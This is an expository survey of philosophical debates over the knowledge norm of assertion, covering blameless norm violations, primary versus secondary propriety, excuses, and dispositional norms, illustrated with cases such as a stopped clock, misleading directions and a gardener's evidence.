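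Brown's earlier paper, *Blame and wrongdoing* (2016), gives a reason to be suspicious of quickly inferring blamelessness from ignorance. Brown imagines someone who gives a peanut sandwich to a child she knows to be allergic. This person believes, correctly and on strong evidence, that the sandwich contains peanuts, but she is in a Gettier case. Perhaps somebody put the wrong label on the sandwich, and the label happens to be right about the peanuts. She therefore isn't in a position to know that she is giving the child peanuts, but she still deserves blame.

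Good evidence that one is complying with a norm may not be enough to excuse breaking it. Suppose a woman's evidence makes it 95 percent likely that a candy bar contains no peanuts. She gives it to a child with a peanut allergy, who has a fatal reaction. Brown thinks she is to blame, because a 5 percent risk was far too high. One could reply that the relevant norm forbids *risking* harm, and that the woman knew she was breaking it. Brown answers that a person can also have misleading evidence about how risky something is, and that when the stakes are high enough, one shouldn't do something that even might be risky.

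People can also be blameless when they knowingly break a norm. Brown discusses an example of Frank Jackson's in which Jill has to choose a drug for a patient, John. She knows that drug B will partly cure him, and that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely while the other would kill him, but she has no idea which. She gives him B. If she ought to do whatever would in fact be best for John, she knowingly breaks that norm, and nobody would blame her.

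These cases refute the claim that people are blameless when, and only when, they aren't in a position to know that they are breaking a norm, but they don't refute Srinivasan's argument, which relies on the quality of a person's will. The woman with the sandwich thought it contained peanuts and handed it over anyway, whereas Fred did his best. Brown explicitly leaves accounts based on quality of will out of her 2016 discussion. But her cases do show that the defense requires more than a failure of luminosity. To show that people can blamelessly break *any* norm, one has to find, for each norm, someone who was careful enough and still broke it in ignorance.

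### Speakers who could have said nothing

Such people are harder to find for norms of assertion than for norms like Fred's, because a speaker can always comply with a norm of assertion by not asserting anything. Srinivasan considers this difficulty in a note, using the example of Arthur, who may eat a certain cake if and only if somebody baked it for him. He can't break the norm as long as he leaves the cake alone, so he seems to have complete control over whether he complies.

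Srinivasan replies with the example of a brain in a vat, which has no body but has illusory experiences of an ordinary life and believes that it has hands. Suppose that one may hold a belief only if one formed it reliably. The brain could have complied by suspending judgment, but it still seems to be a victim of bad luck, perhaps because its evidence is so misleading. Srinivasan also questions whether people can do nothing, since they are always already doing or believing something. This second reply has little force for assertion, because Smith could easily have told the passer-by that he wasn't sure of the way. The first reply does apply to Smith, because nothing in his evidence gave him a reason to hold back.

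However, Srinivasan allows that a norm like Arthur's might be different if people could only have *insufficient* evidence about whether its condition held, never misleading evidence. This matters for blame because Williamson's argument guarantees only borderline ignorance, not misled ignorance. If Nadia realizes that she can't tell whether she still believes the date, she can follow the belief rule by staying silent or by saying "1571, I think". If she flatly answers "1571", she knowingly takes a risk, like the woman with the candy bar, though with far less at stake. A supporter of the belief rule could therefore say that people who break it in borderline cases deserve a little blame for carelessness.

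But people near a boundary don't always realize it. Nadia may be quite sure that she believes the date, as she was the day before, when she did believe it. Her will is the same on both days, and her evidence is almost the same. If she would have deserved no blame for answering on the earlier day, it is hard to see why she would deserve any on the later one. A supporter of the belief rule could blame her on both days. But she complied with the rule on the earlier day, so the blame for that day would have to be for something else, such as breaking a separate rule about taking care.

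People may also be wrong about their own beliefs when they are nowhere near a boundary. A father might say that his son spent the evening at the library, and sincerely think he believes it, but behave in every other way like someone who doesn't. He searches the boy's room, hides the car keys and jumps whenever the phone rings. If his behaviour is a better guide to his beliefs than his own opinion of them, he has broken the belief rule, and he may well be blameless. Psychological evidence gives some support to the possibility of such mistakes. Srinivasan cites Alison Gopnik, Peter Carruthers and Eric Schwitzgebel, who all argue from experiments that people can be mistaken about their own mental states even after sustained reflection in good conditions.

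Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can blamelessly break the evidence rule. Brown describes a detective who correctly works out from her evidence that Mr. Big is guilty. A colleague then tells her that, given how long she has been on duty, her assessment of the evidence is only 50 percent likely to be right. On one view, her total evidence still supports Mr. Big's guilt but is now misleading about what it supports. If that is possible, evidence should also be able to mislead a careful detective into thinking it supports someone's guilt when it doesn't, and she could then blamelessly say that the person was guilty. Other philosophers deny that evidence can be misleading about what it supports.

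### Better and worse alignment

Srinivasan considers a reply on behalf of philosophers who make norms depend on mental states. They could admit that no norm aligns perfectly with blame but say that some align better than others. Close alignment with blame would then be one advantage of a theory, along with simplicity and fit with our intuitions.

Srinivasan observes that anyone who gives this reply must stop treating the mere possibility of blameless violations as a decisive objection, as critics often have. She then argues that the question of which norms align better with blame is largely empirical and cannot be settled from the armchair. Schwitzgebel thinks that we grasp our own imagery, emotions and tactile experience less well than the world around us. If he is right, norms that depend on facts outside the mind might align *better* with blame than norms that depend on mental states.

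It may be possible to break any norm without blame, but that does little to defend the knowledge norm against the belief rule. Knowing something requires believing it, so anyone who breaks the belief rule also breaks the knowledge norm. The father breaks both, while Smith and Jones break only the knowledge norm. So the knowledge norm is likely to have more blameless violations than the belief rule, however badly people know their own minds. It is also likely to have more than the evidence rule if a person can know something only when her evidence supports it.

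A norm can also fail to match blame when people comply with it and still deserve blame. Suppose a man decides on a whim that a mushroom is edible, really believes it, and says so to a hungry friend. He complies with the belief rule but breaks the knowledge norm and the evidence rule. Of the three, the evidence rule seems to fit our judgments about blame best, since Smith and Jones comply with it and the man with the mushroom doesn't.

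So if the main purpose of a norm of assertion were to align with blame, there would be a good case for the evidence rule. Defenders of the knowledge norm have to deny that this is its main purpose and rely on other evidence, such as how people challenge one another's assertions. In her thesis, Srinivasan suggests that whether we have done well sometimes matters more than whether we have done our best, as it might to a passer-by who follows Smith's directions to a closed street.

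### Guidance without certainty

Critics of norms like the knowledge norm also complain that a norm should guide people, and that it can't guide people who can't tell what it requires. If guidance means that people can *always* tell, then no norm provides it. But Srinivasan thinks the ordinary notion of guidance is less demanding. Her first example is a Passover norm that one ought to set one more place at the table than there will be guests at the Seder. Hosts sometimes can't know how many places this is, because a guest may not show up or an unexpected one may arrive. It would still be odd to say that the norm can't guide anyone, since hosts usually know how many people are coming.

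Srinivasan goes further than the Seder example and thinks that a norm can guide people even on occasions when they can't tell what it requires. She imagines a norm for people who hold tickets in a fair lottery: buy a Ferrari today if and only if your ticket will win tomorrow. No ticket holder is in a position to know whether she ought to buy the car. But she knows that her ticket will probably lose, and so that she will probably comply if she doesn't buy one. The norm therefore seems to guide her.

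Srinivasan suggests that a norm can guide a person in a given situation if it has the right relationship to some norm that she can reliably apply there. For the ticket holder, the norm she can apply might be one against buying a Ferrari when her ticket will probably lose. Srinivasan leaves open what the right relationship is, but DeRose and Williamson both propose norms that derive from the knowledge norm and might be related to it in the right way. The knowledge norm itself is more like the Seder norm than the Ferrari norm. People can usually tell whether they know their own address or the result of a match they watched, and when they can't, they can often tell whether they probably know.

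Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, accepts that almost any norm can fail to guide someone, but he still thinks norms should depend on internal mental states. He distinguishes the claim that a single norm can guide everyone in every situation from the claim that in every situation, some norm or other can guide the person in it. The second claim can be true without the first, just as every mountain may have been climbed even though nobody has climbed them all. Bradley thinks the second claim is true and gives a good enough reason to prefer norms based on mental states.

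Suppose, to use his toy example, that people who are cold ought to dance. Someone who is only just cold may not be in a position to know that she is, in which case this norm can't guide her. But she may be in a position to know that she isn't hot, and she can then follow a weaker norm that allows anyone who isn't hot to dance. If she were so close to a boundary that she couldn't know even that, a still weaker norm would apply.

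Bradley then combines all such rules into what he calls the Uber-norm. For each total body of evidence that a person could have access to about her own mental states, it has a clause specifying what someone with exactly that evidence ought to do. One objection is that people can't always tell which clause applies to them, because they can't always tell how much they know. Bradley replies that they don't have to. Someone who knows only that she is cold, and nothing else about her state, can follow the clause for people in that position without knowing that she is in it, as long as she responds reliably to what she knows. Similarly, speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state, and Huckleberry Finn responds to good moral reasons when he doesn't turn in an escaped slave, even though he believes that he should.

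Bradley's argument is about guidance, and he says only that he thinks a similar argument could work for blame. Such an argument probably couldn't restore the Alignment View, because someone who reliably responds to what she knows can still occasionally respond wrongly, and the mistake may not be her fault if she can't tell which clause applies to her. Also, if people can follow a norm without knowing that its condition holds, it is less clear why they can't follow the knowledge norm in the same way. Nadia could respond to the fact that she knows the date without knowing that she knows it. Bradley suggests that internal states may be special because they are better integrated with the systems that control behavior. That could explain why a fading memory can guide what Nadia says while a closed street can't guide what Smith says.

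Bradley's approach is more useful for working out what a speaker should do when she can't tell whether she knows. A norm that depended on how faint Nadia's memory seems to her could require her to say "1571, I think". But such a norm could not require Smith to be more cautious than usual, because everything he can access in his own mind is the same as on a day when the street is open. Any norm that depends only on what he can access must therefore permit him to give the same directions whether the street is open or closed.

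## Primary and secondary propriety

The knowledge norm, unlike a norm of that kind, permits Smith to give his directions on an ordinary day but not on the day when Benefit Street is closed. Keith DeRose's *Assertion, Knowledge, and Context* (2002) keeps the knowledge norm but adds a second way to assess assertions. An assertion is proper in the primary sense if the speaker knows what she asserts, and in the secondary sense if she reasonably thinks she knows it. Smith's directions are proper in the secondary sense on both days, but in the primary sense only when the street is open.

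A speaker can satisfy either condition without the other, which gives four combinations:

| Does the speaker know? | Does she reasonably think she knows? | Primary sense | Secondary sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Proper | Proper | Smith gives directions on an ordinary day |
| No | Yes | Improper | Proper | Smith gives the same directions when the street is closed |
| Yes | No | Proper | Improper | A mathematician announces a theorem after experts wrongly reject her proof |
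| No | No | Improper | Improper | A man announces tomorrow's weather because he saw it in a crystal ball |

Most of the debate concerns speakers like Smith on the day of the closure. The mathematician, who has the opposite problem, comes from Williamson's *Epistemological Ambivalence*. She proves a surprising theorem and shows the proof to several distinguished colleagues, who all tell her that it contains a subtle fallacy. She can't quite follow their explanations, because the only mistakes are in their objections. Williamson thinks that, in at least some versions of the story, she can set the criticism aside and know that the proof is valid because she clearly understands how it works. But she has strong reason to think that she doesn't know this. If she announces the theorem, she complies with the knowledge norm by ignoring well-qualified critics, a habit that would usually lead her into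 error. Some epistemologists would say that her colleagues' testimony destroys her knowledge. If misleading testimony always did that, it would be hard to find anyone who knew something while reasonably thinking that she didn't.

DeRose needs the secondary sense as much as other defenders of the norm do, even though he also holds that the standards for "knowing" vary with the context of the person using the word. Boyd points out in *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* that saying Smith knows the way by relaxed standards doesn't solve the problem, since a reasonable belief can be false in any context.

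### Secondary propriety and excuses

Boult (2017), in *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, notes that DeRose never explicitly connects "secondarily proper" with "excused", and that he discusses secondary propriety only briefly, considering how often people cite him for it. The two terms are easy to treat as equivalent, but Jennifer Lackey, who rejects the idea of secondary propriety, doesn't seem to connect them either. Mikkel Gerken and Clayton Littlejohn do see a close connection, and Jason Stanley and John Hawthorne speak of excuses when they defend a knowledge norm for practical reasoning.

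The table gives some reason to distinguish the two ideas. The mathematician hasn't broken the knowledge norm, so she has nothing to excuse under it, yet her assertion is secondarily improper. Smith's directions on an ordinary day are secondarily proper, and he needs no excuse for them. Some excuses also don't depend on what the speaker reasonably thinks. Williamson mentions being distraught with grief. Leite, in *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, adds that a speaker may escape blame for a defective assertion because making a perfect one isn't very important in the circumstances. So it seems that any assertion can be assessed for secondary propriety, which provides one kind of excuse when the speaker has broken the norm.

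Defenders of the norm also disagree about what the second assessment requires. DeRose asks whether the speaker reasonably thought she knew. In *Knowledge and its Limits*, Williamson calls an assertion reasonable when it is very probable on the speaker's evidence that she knows. Stanley and Hawthorne excuse a speaker who "cannot be expected to know" that she doesn't know. In *Norms of Assertion*, Oppy says the secondary norm requires speakers to do their best to comply with the primary one, and notes that this differs from reasonably thinking that they have complied.

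Smith passes all four tests. The man with the crystal ball might pass the test of doing his best, because he may be trying very hard to say only what he knows. Stone (2007) uses a crystal ball in *Contextualism and Warranted Assertion* to argue that merely trying to follow the knowledge norm can't make an assertion proper, even in a secondary sense. DeRose includes the word "reasonably" in his account to exclude people like this.

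### Where the second assessment comes from

Lackey objects that there is no room for a second assessment. Either a speaker is open to criticism as an asserter, in which case she has broken the norm, or she isn't. Boyd discusses her example of Toby, a quarterback who loses a contact lens and steps over the line of scrimmage before throwing a forward pass, which the rules of American football forbid. Toby reasonably thinks he is still behind the line, but he gets a penalty because the rules make no exception for reasonable mistakes.

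Boyd answers with a basketball player who deliberately fouls to stop the clock when his team is about to lose, and so plays well by breaking a rule. That case involves strategy rather than ignorance, so a closer comparison with Toby would be a quarterback who crosses the line because he doesn't bother to check where he is. The referee penalizes both men equally, but a coach would criticize only the careless one, and would criticize him as a football player.

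Williamson uses a norm unrelated to speech to explain where assessments like the coach's come from. The norm is that you should water the plants if and only if they need it, and you have to apply it in light of your evidence about them. If it is wrong not to water them when they need it, then in a related sense it is wrong not to water them when you have good evidence that they need it. Similarly, it is wrong in this sense to water them when you have good evidence that they don't. The original norm therefore gives rise to two evidential secondary norms, which require you to act as your evidence suggests the original norm requires. A probability of 80 percent may count as good evidence, so you can have good evidence for something false.

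Williamson says that these derived norms matter when we assess the gardener, although the purpose of the original norm is to keep the plants healthy. He accepts that if the plants don't need water and you don't water them, it makes no difference to them whether you also followed your evidence. But if you had good evidence that they were dry and left them alone out of laziness, something went wrong with you, even though the plants are thriving. Similarly, something went right with you if you watered them on good but misleading evidence and they are now wilting.

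He denies that this is just an assessment of the gardener's intentions, since a lazy gardener may sincerely intend to water the plants whenever they need it. It is also more than an assessment of the gardener's general dispositions, for which Williamson has separate derived norms. Someone who is usually reliable can still ignore the evidence one afternoon, and that failure matters in its own right.

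The comparison with assertion isn't exact, because the norm about plants requires watering them in some cases and forbids it in others, whereas the knowledge norm never requires anyone to assert anything. By Williamson's reasoning, the knowledge norm should therefore give rise to only one evidential norm, which forbids asserting something when you have good evidence that you don't know it.

That norm is weaker than DeRose's condition. Suppose Nadia's evidence makes it equally likely that she does and doesn't still know the date of the Battle of Lepanto. She can't reasonably think that she knows it, so on DeRose's account answering "1571" would be improper in the secondary sense. But she doesn't have good evidence that she *doesn't* know it, so she wouldn't break the norm that Williamson's reasoning supports. To reach DeRose's condition, one has to add that it is wrong to assert something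 without good evidence that one knows it. This is plausible if breaking the knowledge norm is bad enough that speakers shouldn't take an even chance of breaking it.

Because of this difference, speakers can also avoid a conflict that gardeners can face. If the plants need water but the gardener has good evidence that they don't, he must break either the original norm or one derived from it. Smith and the mathematician can comply with both the knowledge norm and the norm derived from it by saying nothing.

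### Why the derived norm can't replace the original

We may assess Smith favorably because he followed his evidence, but Williamson gives two reasons not to replace an original norm, here the knowledge norm, with the evidential norm derived from it. One is that the original norm explains the derived one. It makes sense to water plants when there is good evidence that they need it only because it makes sense to water them when they need it.

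The other reason is that this replacement starts a regress. Suppose we replace the original norm with an evidential one because a gardener can't always tell whether the plants need water. He can't always tell whether he has good evidence that they need it, either, so we should also replace the evidential norm with one about whether he has good evidence *that he has good evidence* that they need it. The same reasoning would apply to that norm and to every one after it.

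The regress would end if some level were transparent, so that a gardener could always tell what his evidence supported. Having good evidence that he had good evidence might then be the same as having good evidence. But Williamson's anti-luminosity argument implies that the gardener can't always distinguish a probability just above 80 percent from one just below it. His mistakes may also be much larger. Williamson says it may be hard to know whether complex statistical data support or undermine a hypothesis about a virus.

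He also describes people whose evidence appears to include something that it doesn't. For example, a gardener might seem to remember finding the soil dry this morning when he is really remembering yesterday. On Williamson's view, "the soil was dry this morning" isn't part of the gardener's evidence, and without it he may lack good evidence that the plants need water. But he has good evidence that he has such evidence. One could reply that seeming to remember dry soil is itself good evidence that the soil was dry, so he does have good evidence that the plants need water. Williamson admits that such stories need more detail to be fully convincing, and relies partly on formal models. In some of these, a person's evidence includes a proposition but also makes it almost certain that the proposition isn't included.

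Williamson concludes that we may have to accept an infinite hierarchy of derived norms. This is less troubling than it sounds, because each norm adds another way to assess the gardener without replacing the earlier ones. If each norm replaced the one before it, we would never reach a final norm.

However, the regress doesn't show that knowledge is the right starting point. Someone who thinks speakers should assert only what their evidence supports could treat that as the original norm and derive further norms from it.

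Igor Douven offers a reason to start with a weaker norm. Suppose someone says that bartenders should serve alcohol only to people aged 18 or over, but that anyone who serves a 16-year-old is blameless. Douven says that the real age limit would then be 16. Similarly, if speakers are always blameless when they assert what is rationally credible to them, the real norm for assertion would be rational credibility.

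Boyd replies by imagining cunning 16-year-olds who pass for adults with convincing fake IDs, facial prosthetics and casual references to the 1980s. Anyone who served them would be blameless, but nobody would amend the law to let them drink. The law is meant to restrict alcohol to people mature enough for it, and an exception for good disguises would undermine that. However, if 16-year-olds turned out to be as mature as 18-year-olds, there would be a good case for lowering the age limit. Boyd has no general test for when blameless violations should change a rule, but he thinks they must reveal something important about the nature or purpose of the activity.

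The purpose of assertion therefore matters. If assertion is meant to give listeners something they can rely on, then Smith's passer-by, who ends up at a closed street, is like the wilting plant. Jones is a harder case because his listener gets the correct time, so the comparison with plants supports a norm requiring truth more clearly than one requiring knowledge. Oppy thinks the proper function of assertion is to express belief, and on that view even Smith's directions serve their purpose.

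### Speakers who can't think about their own knowledge

Gerken argues that DeRose's condition is too sophisticated for some speakers to meet. His target is the knowledge norm for action, on which one should treat something as a reason for acting only if one knows it, but a similar objection applies to assertion. Suppose a small child sees a realistic fake apple and says, "There's an apple." She doesn't know this, because it is false, but nobody would criticize her for saying it. She may be too young to think "I know there is an apple", in which case she can't reasonably think that she knows. DeRose's account would then put her in the same row of the table as the man with the crystal ball.

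Gerken supports this with the false belief test, in which a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Young children tend to point to where the object really is. Gerken thinks a good explanation is that they lack the concept of belief, and takes this as evidence that they can't think of themselves as knowing things either. This evidence would be weaker if children acquired the concept of knowledge before the concept of belief, a question Boult sets aside. Still, children can plausibly talk about apples for some time before they can think about their own knowledge of apples.

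One reply is to require only sufficient evidence. The child would need evidence that could justify her in thinking that she knew, but she wouldn't have to think so. Gerken answers that this no longer explains why she deserves an excuse. We usually excuse people who have done something commendable in unfortunate circumstances, and merely having evidence is not commendable. The man with the crystal ball, for instance, might have read and ignored a reliable weather forecast that happened to agree with the ball. He would then have good evidence for his prediction, but he would deserve no credit because he didn't use it.

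The child deserves some credit, because she says "apple" in response to what she sees. A defender of the norm could therefore require speakers to *respond* to sufficient evidence. This would exclude the man with the crystal ball and include the child, without requiring her to have any thoughts about knowledge. It would also avoid an objection from Stone, who says that taking oneself to know something may involve an inner assertion, "I know this". When the speaker doesn't know, the knowledge norm forbids this inner assertion too. If the inner assertion is proper only in a secondary sense, she must also take herself to know that she knows, which requires a further inner assertion, and so on. Responding to evidence doesn't require the first inner assertion, so the regress doesn't start.

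The weaker norm that Williamson's reasoning about plants supports is even easier for the child to satisfy. She complies because she has no good evidence that she *doesn't* know there is an apple. Williamson says that norms of this kind can apply to any creature with a cognitive life, whether or not it can reflect on itself. He compares a false belief to a heart that can't pump blood, which is defective although nobody blames it, and he allows that intelligent robots might have beliefs that are defective in the same way. But a creature with no evidence about what it knows would satisfy the weaker norm even when it was guessing, so it deserves little credit for complying. Stanley and Hawthorne's condition has a similar weakness, since nobody can expect a small child to know that she doesn't know something, however carelessly she speaks.

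A different reply, which draws on Littlejohn's version of the distinction between excuse and exemption, is that small children are exempt and so don't need an excuse. Boult doubts that the child is clearly exempt. One reason to share his doubt is that an adult would have made the same mistake about the apple, and we would forgive the adult because the fake was so realistic, so the child's age seems irrelevant. Exemption also wouldn't explain why the child has done better than another child of the same age who says that there is an apple on the table without looking.

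Williamson's norms about dispositions offer another way to excuse the child, since they too make no demand that she think about her own knowledge.

### Is the distinction ad hoc?

Gerken also uses the example of the child to argue that the distinction is ad hoc, serving only to save the knowledge norm. Defenders of the norm say that Smith has an excuse because he reasonably thought he knew the way. The child doesn't meet this condition, so they need another reason if they want to say that she has an excuse too. Gerken thinks the only reason they have given is that she would otherwise be a counterexample.

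Requiring speakers to respond to sufficient evidence would provide such a reason. The examples of gardeners, bartenders and quarterbacks also show that the distinction between following a rule and following one's evidence about it is useful outside this debate. But critics may accept the distinction elsewhere and still think it is an unnecessary complication here. Stone asks why we should "bifurcate warrant beyond necessity" when a simpler account might do. Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter, whom Boyd quotes, argue that a practice with a strict rule and a system of excuses is more complex than one with a less demanding rule, because participants have to keep track of which violations are excusable.

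Boyd replies that the simpler rules, including Gerken's, need a second assessment too. Gerken's rule allows people to act on a belief if they have enough warrant for it, and how much is enough depends on factors such as the stakes, the urgency and the other available actions. Boyd describes someone who has good grounds for thinking she has only two options when there is a third, so she may reasonably think she has enough warrant to act when she doesn't. If nobody would criticize her, Gerken also has to distinguish complying with his rule from reasonably thinking one has complied.

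This weakens the argument from simplicity, but the rival norms may still need the second assessment less often. Oppy observes that the gap between complying with a norm and reasonably thinking one does is much larger when the norm depends on facts the speaker may be unable to detect. Both Smith and Jones need the second assessment under the knowledge norm, and neither needs it under a norm of reasonable belief.

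The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another complaint, that the appeal to excuses is too general. If defenders could classify every apparent counterexample as a blameless violation, no example could count against the knowledge norm. DeRose avoids this by saying that the norm would be too strong if someone could properly assert something that she doesn't even reasonably take herself to know.

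Stone claims to have found one. A friend who is desperate to borrow money says that he has bought Stone a lottery ticket. Stone replies that the odds of winning are one in five billion. When the friend points out that he doesn't *know* he will lose, Stone agrees, but still says, "I'm going to lose the lottery." A defender of the norm could say that this means "I'm almost certainly going to lose", which Stone does know, but Stone insists that he means the stronger claim. He thinks that flat assertions about lottery tickets usually sound wrong only because they suggest that the speaker has heard the result, and his friend doesn't think he has. If the assertion is proper, a defender can't explain this by secondary propriety, since Stone has just admitted that he doesn't know.

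## Norms about the speaker's dispositions

On DeRose's account, a speaker who breaks the knowledge norm has still done well if she reasonably thinks she knows, but a small child may be too young to think that. Williamson's account of excuses avoids this difficulty because it depends on what a certain kind of speaker would do, whatever that speaker thinks about her own knowledge. Williamson presents the account in *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios*, a paper about belief, but Heil notes in *Finding Excuses for J=K* (2022) that it can also help to defend the knowledge norm of assertion.

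### Promises and clocks

On this account, any primary norm, such as the norm that one ought to keep one's promises, generates two others. The dispositional secondary norm is to be the sort of person who generally keeps promises. The tertiary norm is to do what such a person would do in the situation. Someone who is not a promise-keeper can still comply with the tertiary norm by acting like one. Both derived norms matter because people who follow them usually keep their promises.

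On Williamson's account, people have an excuse when they break the primary norm but comply with the tertiary norm. Lasonen-Aarnio gives an example in *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*. A man borrows a book from you and promises to return it. He keeps it in a particular place on his shelf and checks the cover before he brings it back, but a trickster has swapped the covers, and he hands you the wrong book. He has broken his promise, but he has an excuse because he did what a reliable promise-keeper would have done.

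In another version of the story, the man has forgotten which book he borrowed. His shelves are full of other people's books, so he picks one at random to return, and it happens to be yours. This time he keeps his promise and needs no excuse, although a promise-keeper would have acted differently.

The primary norm for assertion is the knowledge norm. The dispositional secondary norm is to be generally disposed to assert only what one knows, and the tertiary norm is to speak as someone with that disposition would. Such a person in Jones's position would have looked at the trusty clock, read 2:05 and said so, so Jones has an excuse for breaking the knowledge norm. He would have this excuse even if he were usually careless about what he said, as long as he did what a careful speaker would have done on this occasion.

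The child who sees a fake apple and says "There's an apple" has the same excuse. A child who generally says only what she knows about the things in front of her would have said it too, without having to think about knowledge first. The account doesn't excuse the man who consults a crystal ball about the weather, or Stone, who says flatly that he will lose the lottery just after admitting that he doesn't know it.

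### Reckless believers

Anyone who complies with the dispositional secondary norm also complies with the tertiary norm. If you are a promise-keeper, whatever you do is something a promise-keeper would do in your situation, because a promise-keeper is doing it. Jessica Brown's book *Fallibilism* (2018) turns this into an objection, which Heil reports in detail.

Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport at Christmas. Anna often drives the route, and it has never taken her more than an hour. She believes that it will take an hour and a half at most, but a pile-up on the motorway brings the town to a standstill. Bertrand hardly ever drives there. He is flirting with a colleague at his office party, and he convinces himself through wishful thinking that half an hour will be enough, which it wouldn't be even in normal traffic. Both beliefs are false, and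 we can suppose that Anna and Bertrand are generally disposed to believe only what they know.

Anna clearly has an excuse for her false belief, and Bertrand doesn't seem to have one. But on Williamson's account he does, because he is the sort of person who generally believes only what he knows. The same problem arises if Bertrand tells his grandmother on the phone that the drive takes half an hour. As long as he usually asserts only what he knows, he has an excuse for this assertion on that account, however careless it was. His good record may be a reason to forgive him, but the assertion was still careless.

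Williamson acknowledges that even the best of us can have "a blip", so doing what a generally compliant person would do may be "an unhelpfully weak condition". One could argue that Bertrand lacks the general disposition, because someone who has it fails to know only when something outside him interferes, and nothing interfered with Bertrand. Heil answers that hardly anyone would then have the disposition, since nearly everyone is occasionally careless.

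### Doing what a knower does

Heil's own repair is to replace the general disposition with many specific ones. A monk, for example, may be coolheaded because he meditates and sees every event as part of his fate, while someone else may be too apathetic to get upset. People can likewise be disposed to know things in different ways, such as by perception, testimony, deduction or generalizing from experience. On Heil's version of the tertiary norm, a person complies only if she forms her belief in one of these ways and believes what someone disposed to know things in that way would believe. Anna complies because she generalized from many earlier drives. Bertrand has no excuse because he relied on wishful thinking, which is not a way of coming to know anything.

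Heil supports this with the example of a man who is excellent at mathematics and bad at finding out about anything else. He is shortsighted, mishears things and believes whatever people tell him. While he is carefully working on a proof, a colleague interrupts him, and he mixes up two variables without noticing, which leads to a false result. Heil thinks this man has an excuse, although he has no general disposition to believe only what he knows. His talent for proofs would not excuse him for believing a silly rumor. The excuse depends on whether he was doing what a good mathematician does when he made the mistake.

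Heil proposes that a way of knowing is a method that yields knowledge in normal conditions, since excuses are for extraordinary circumstances. A security guard at an electronics store ought to prevent theft, but he has an excuse if a heavily armed gang robs the store. The proposal fits Jones's case well, because reading a trusty clock normally tells people the time, and a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago is not normal.

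The mathematician is a harder case for Heil's proposal. A colleague's interruption is not extraordinary. Also, we can excuse the mathematician only if we describe his method broadly, as doing a proof carefully, which normally yields knowledge, rather than as doing a proof with two variables mixed up, which does not. But if broad descriptions are acceptable, Bertrand could say that his method was to estimate the length of a familiar kind of journey, which normally works well enough. Heil's verdicts on the two men are plausible, but it isn't clear that one could reach them from the account without already having an opinion about which of them deserves an excuse.

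Another possibility is that Williamson has misstated the tertiary norm. In his example, Connie is generally disposed to avoid contradictions, but a device scrambles her working memory and she comes to believe that 179 both is and is not prime. Her belief therefore counts as one that a person with that disposition would have in her situation. Williamson concludes that complying with the tertiary norm can't make a belief justified, because nobody would say that Connie's belief is justified.

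Some philosophers instead conclude from the example that the tertiary norm should require people to *manifest* a disposition to comply with the primary norm. Merely doing what someone with that disposition would do isn't enough, because it might mean copying one of that person's lapses. In the example, the device stops Connie from exercising her ability to spot contradictions, much as carbon dioxide stops a match from lighting. A pianist who asks herself how Horowitz would play a piece isn't interested in how he would play it with stage fright. These philosophers argue that, similarly, we care about what a consistent thinker would believe only because consistent thinkers normally exercise their ability to spot contradictions.

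This version deals with Bertrand without a list of ways of knowing. He had a good disposition but wasn't exercising it at the party, whereas Jones was exercising his when he looked at the clock. However, Connie now loses her excuse, although what happened was hardly her fault. The natural reply is that she has a different kind of excuse. Lasonen-Aarnio mentions people who are jetlagged or under the influence of drugs, whom we may excuse without admiring anything about their beliefs. If that is right, a norm about dispositions can account only for excuses like Jones's, which reflect well on the speaker.

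Brown considered several changes to the tertiary norm and concluded that none would save Williamson's account. *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (Larrauri Pertierra, 2026) nevertheless defends a modified version against the criticism that "excuse" is too coarse a category to separate beliefs that differ in quality. Defenders of the knowledge norm use excuses to explain away the intuition that beliefs like Jones's are justified, and Larrauri Pertierra warns that a careless answer to the criticism could leave them unable to do so. For example, if they distinguish Jones from Bertrand by giving Jones a great deal of credit for how he formed his belief, a critic may ask why this credit doesn't amount to justification. Larrauri Pertierra's solution preserves a principle about excuses on which the original explanation depends.

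### Knowledge in spite of the evidence

Jones speaks without knowledge but shows a good disposition. Lasonen-Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, argues that the reverse can also happen. Suzy looks at a red object in ordinary light and knows that it is red. A highly reliable authority then tells her that trick lighting is making everything in the room look red. The authority is mistaken, but Suzy has no particular reason to think so. She ignores the warning and keeps believing that the object is red.

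Most epistemologists would say Suzy no longer knows this, because the misleading testimony has defeated her knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks she may still know it. Suzy's belief was safe when she formed it, since she could not easily have been wrong about the color. If she keeps the belief, the authority's mistake doesn't make it easier for her to be wrong.

Trusting one's eyes after such a warning is generally an unreliable method, but it can still produce safe beliefs, because safety depends on what could easily have happened on this occasion. Lasonen-Aarnio compares it to using a faulty barometer that gives correct readings only when the air pressure is low. Someone who uses the barometer only high in the mountains can form safe beliefs with it.

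Suzy's method may actually be reliable. Perhaps her method is to believe what she *sees*, even when there is evidence that she shouldn't trust her eyes. Nobody can see that an object is red unless it is red, so whenever Suzy succeeds in following this method, her belief is true. But no human could adopt the method without also becoming disposed to believe things she only *seems* to see, despite similar warnings. Such warnings are often correct, so this disposition would often lead her into error. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a method can be good without being a good method to adopt. Suzy's knowledge is unreasonable because she keeps it only by manifesting a bad disposition.

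Lasonen-Aarnio compares this with a mountaineer who makes the first ascent of a very difficult route on Annapurna. She carries no spare gas and turns back very late. With a heavier bag, she could not have climbed the hardest part. She reaches the top, but anyone who hopes to climb many mountains would be foolish to climb like that.

If Suzy says the object is red, she complies with the knowledge norm, but someone who had heard the warning could fairly criticize her for ignoring it. That criticism doesn't show that she lacked knowledge, just as our sympathy for Jones doesn't show that he had it.

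This depends on whether Suzy still knows. Ernest Sosa and John Greco hold, roughly, that knowledge has to come from a person's competence, and ignoring a reliable authority doesn't look very competent. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that even Sosa allows some help from the environment, since he accepts that an archer's long shot can be skillful when the arrow needed a gust of wind to reach the target. That reply is not conclusive, because the wind helped an archer who was already shooting well, whereas Suzy kept her belief only by doing something badly.

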